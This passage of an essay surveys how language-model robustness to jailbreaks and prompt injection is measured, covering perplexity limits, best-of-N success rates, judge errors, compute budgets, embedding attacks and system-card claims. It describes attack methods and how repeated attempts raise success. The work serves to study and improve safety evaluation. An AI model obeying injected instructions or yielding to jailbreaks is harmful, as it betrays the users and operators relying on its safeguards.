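Rando and colleagues also argue that the same dangerous knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard to define what a chatbot must never output, or to check that it never does. This is their reply to the view that jailbreaks are an easier problem than robust image classification because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier must recognize cats and still never call a dog a cat. For scientific work, they recommend formal subproblems like the norm ball, which they describe as a necessary but not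 sufficient test that at least made methods comparable.

### The case for simpler tests

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They write that language-model research lacks things image research had, including clear goals, standard datasets and reliable attacks. They call the old norm constraints "tractable but incomplete" and count them as an advantage, because researchers could enforce them exactly and compare results across papers.

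Language-model researchers also lack a useful check that image researchers have. An image attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, and Athalye and colleagues treated anything less as a sign of a faulty test. Automated attacks on language models often fail without any limit, even against undefended models, so a low success rate may mean only that the attack is weak.

Schwinn and colleagues propose narrower tasks that a program can score. One tests only whether a model can be made to use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another trains a model not to reveal a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Success is then unambiguous, and because researchers know in advance that a successful input exists, they know that an attack that finds nothing is at fault. Zhang and colleagues had used the same kind of check when they re-evaluated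 the image defense Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

These tasks make it easier to judge whether an attack succeeded, since a slur is easy to recognize in a reply, but they don't limit what the attacker can write to get it. Schwinn and colleagues also acknowledge that success on a simple task may not carry over to real systems, just as defenses against norm-bounded attacks failed against simple color changes. Real systems can also screen a model's replies for harmful meaning, which isn't possible with an image classifier that outputs only a label.

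### A limit on improbable prompts

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replace the radius with a limit on how unusual a prompt may be. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of text. Perplexity measures how surprising a passage is under these counts. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven neighboring pairs, it is

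$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

A prompt is allowed if every such window has a perplexity below 38,276. If six of a window's seven pairs each have a probability of 1 in 100 and the other has 1 in a million, the perplexity is about 370 and the window passes. If all seven have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity is 100,000 and it fails. The limit allows an occasional unlikely pair of words but excludes strings of gibberish.

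Anyone can check whether a prompt qualifies by looking up its pairs in a table, and the limit is the same for every model attacked. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass, which gives it a stated basis that the usual image radii lacked.

That basis holds mainly for English. The filter rejected 69% of 300 test requests when they were translated into Finnish, 52% in Polish and none in Chinese, compared with 0.3% of the English originals. The same numerical limit can therefore be loose in one language and severe in another.

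The limit only lowered the strongest attack's average success rate across ten models from 89% to 82% once Boreiko and colleagues had adapted the attack to it. A stricter limit, which 95% of ordinary text passes, held the same attack to about 25% on Llama 2 7B in a test with 50 requests. Enforcing that limit would also block far more innocent messages.

The perplexity limit admits every fluent sentence, harmful or harmless, whereas a norm ball keeps the attacker near an input whose correct label is known. The limit also applies to a single message, so it doesn't cover attacks carried out over a long conversation. A judge still has to score the replies, and Boreiko and colleagues remark that a judge able to detect every jailbreak would itself solve the problem, much as a perfect image distance would amount to a perfect classifier.

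### Counting attempts

Another option is to leave the prompt free and limit how often the attacker may try. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, study the success rate at N attempts, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N independent attempts works. If θ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds on a given request,

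$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^N\right]$$

where the average is over requests. Suppose every request to model A has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, while model B always fails on one request in ten and never on the others. Both score 10% at one attempt. At 50 attempts, model A scores 99.5% and model B still scores 10%.

The ranking of attacks can likewise change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one that was weaker after one attempt was stronger after 15 attempts.

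Large values of N are expensive to test, so they fit a distribution to the values of θ and extrapolate with

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here α comes from the fit and is smaller when many requests are very hard to break. With 60% success at 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 84%. In their tests, estimates of success at 1,000 attempts based on data from 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't describe a person who learns from each refusal. The fit also applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests.

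Leaving out N, the number of tries per request, can make a comparison meaningless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published result in which one attack scored 89% with 392 tries per request and another scored 31% with one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

They propose that a claim specify what counts as success, which distribution of harmful goals the test requests represent, and the attacker's resources and constraints. The claim should also specify how the score combines repeated attempts. This restores most of a threat model, but each research group still chooses its own constraints, so two claims that specify all of these things may not be comparable.

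Requests can be mislabeled. One benchmark has a category of ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them. A model that answers the other nine may be doing nothing wrong, just as a classifier is right to change its answer when the digit in the image changes.

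Judges also introduce errors that differ between models. If α is now the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the expected score for single attempts is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models each have a true rate of 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge's TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on the first model's replies, the first model scores 60%. If they are 76% and 16% on the second model's replies, the second scores 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge.

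More attempts also make false alarms more likely. Boreiko and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 2,000 replies, and the judge they used wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless replies as successful attacks. If such errors were independent, at least one of 50 harmless replies would be flagged 87% of the time. Errors on similar replies are probably correlated, so the real figure should be lower, but an error rate that is acceptable for one attempt may still be too high for 50.

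### Counting computation

Attack attempts can differ enormously in how much computation they require. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the attacker's effort in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. It plots success rate against average computation per request and reports how much computation is needed to reach 50% success. If attacks succeed against one model on the first attempt and another on the tenth, the success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both, but the second model takes about ten times as much computation to break.

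The measure puts very different attacks on one scale, but it combines a model's resistance with the computation needed to run it. A gradient-based attack took 20 trillion operations to reach 50% success against a model with half a billion parameters, and 400 trillion against one with 7 billion. In the paper's formula, the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its size, and the second model is 14 times as large, so much of the 20-fold difference probably reflects the extra computation in each step. Some of it is real resistance, since the success rate after ten attempts also fell from 99% to 73%.

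Rankings still depend on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a model with a version that had extra safety training. An attack that uses a second language model needed more computation to break the safety-trained version, 45 trillion operations compared with 31 trillion for the original. The gradient-based attack reversed the ranking, reaching 50% success against the safety-trained version at 189 trillion operations but never reaching 50% against the original within the ten attempts allowed. The paper records the original as requiring infinite computation, but a better attack could make that figure finite.

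Researchers disagree about whether making attacks take more computation counts as robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues say it does, because security engineers have long rated systems by the effort needed to break them. Athalye and colleagues had earlier rejected limits on an attacker's computing time for image defenses. Boreiko and colleagues take a similar view. They compared their word-pair filter with one that uses the language model's own perplexity. The adapted attack succeeded on 62% of requests against both, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the second filter. They say this difference gives a false sense of robustness.

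An estimate of how much computation an attack needs is useful to a company deciding how much protection it needs this year. It is less useful as a lasting property of a model, because a more efficient attack lowers it and because it leaves out the time of skilled people, who need very little computation. Testing with a small attack budget can also make a defense look stronger than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a search model with and without adversarial training, which seemed to help much more under a small attack budget than under one that allowed up to 16 times as many candidate texts.

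### Norm balls inside the model and on images

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. These numbers can vary continuously, so researchers can add a change δ to them, require ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and use PGD again. The attacker's limit is then exact, and adversarial risk and adversarial training keep their original definitions.

But hardly any point in such a ball corresponds to text. If the nearest other token is at distance 1 and ε is 0.1, the ball around a token contains no other token, so a guarantee over the ball covers only the original prompt. If ε is large enough to include other tokens, some of them may reverse the prompt's meaning. Users who can only type can't submit the points between tokens, so failures there may not matter in practice. Schwinn and colleagues describe attacks on a model's internal representations as mainly a development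 tool, since they require access to the weights.

Multimodal models accept images as well as text, and an L∞ limit of 8/255 on the image means the same as it does on CIFAR-10. The limit is reasonable when the attacker tampers with someone else's picture and a person may look at it. It serves no purpose when the attacker is a user who wants harmful output, because that user can upload any picture. In both cases the accompanying text needs its own limit, and a free-text reply still needs a judge.

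OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests that combine images with disallowed requests. The score is the share of safe replies, and the card mentions no limit on pixel changes.

### Claims in system cards

The same card uses three forms of claim for attacks in text. The first is a refusal rate on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which other language models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI points out that the older models' low scores are therefore expected. The prompts weren't written to defeat the new model, and such attacks tend to be weaker than direct ones, as they were against the MIT group's CIFAR-10 model. To test whether the result generalizes, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

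The second form is closer to a norm-bounded claim. An automated attacker converses with the model and adapts to its replies, and the model succeeds at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The model's success rate never rises as n grows, just as robust accuracy never rises as the radius grows. But this rate is measured against OpenAI's attackers, so it is only an upper bound on the model's success rate against the best possible attackers.

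The third is an average over single attempts. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The model resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, an 18-fold drop in failures. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. At the earlier success rate of 3.77%, about 55 attempts would give the same chance.

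OpenAI tested jailbreaks on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in use. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the test doesn't estimate how often an attacker would defeat the whole product.

The choice of test prompts can also change a score. For its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI removed prompts on which all its models had been consistently safe, because the models were passing nearly every test. If a model fails on 5 of 100 prompts and the company removes 80 that no model fails on, the score drops from 95% to 75% even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI also traced some errors in that test to the grader. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating any attack success rate as an absolute property of a model, since a new attack or protocol can change it substantially.

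The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. It also states that the company has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This second statement describes the results of a search, so a jailbreak discovered later wouldn't make it false. The card has separate prompt-injection tests for coding, computer use and web browsing.

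Results for an earlier model show how much this separation matters. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a prompt-injection success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, practically all attacks would have succeeded long before the 200th attempt, so some attacks must have been far harder than others, which the single-attempt rate alone could not show.
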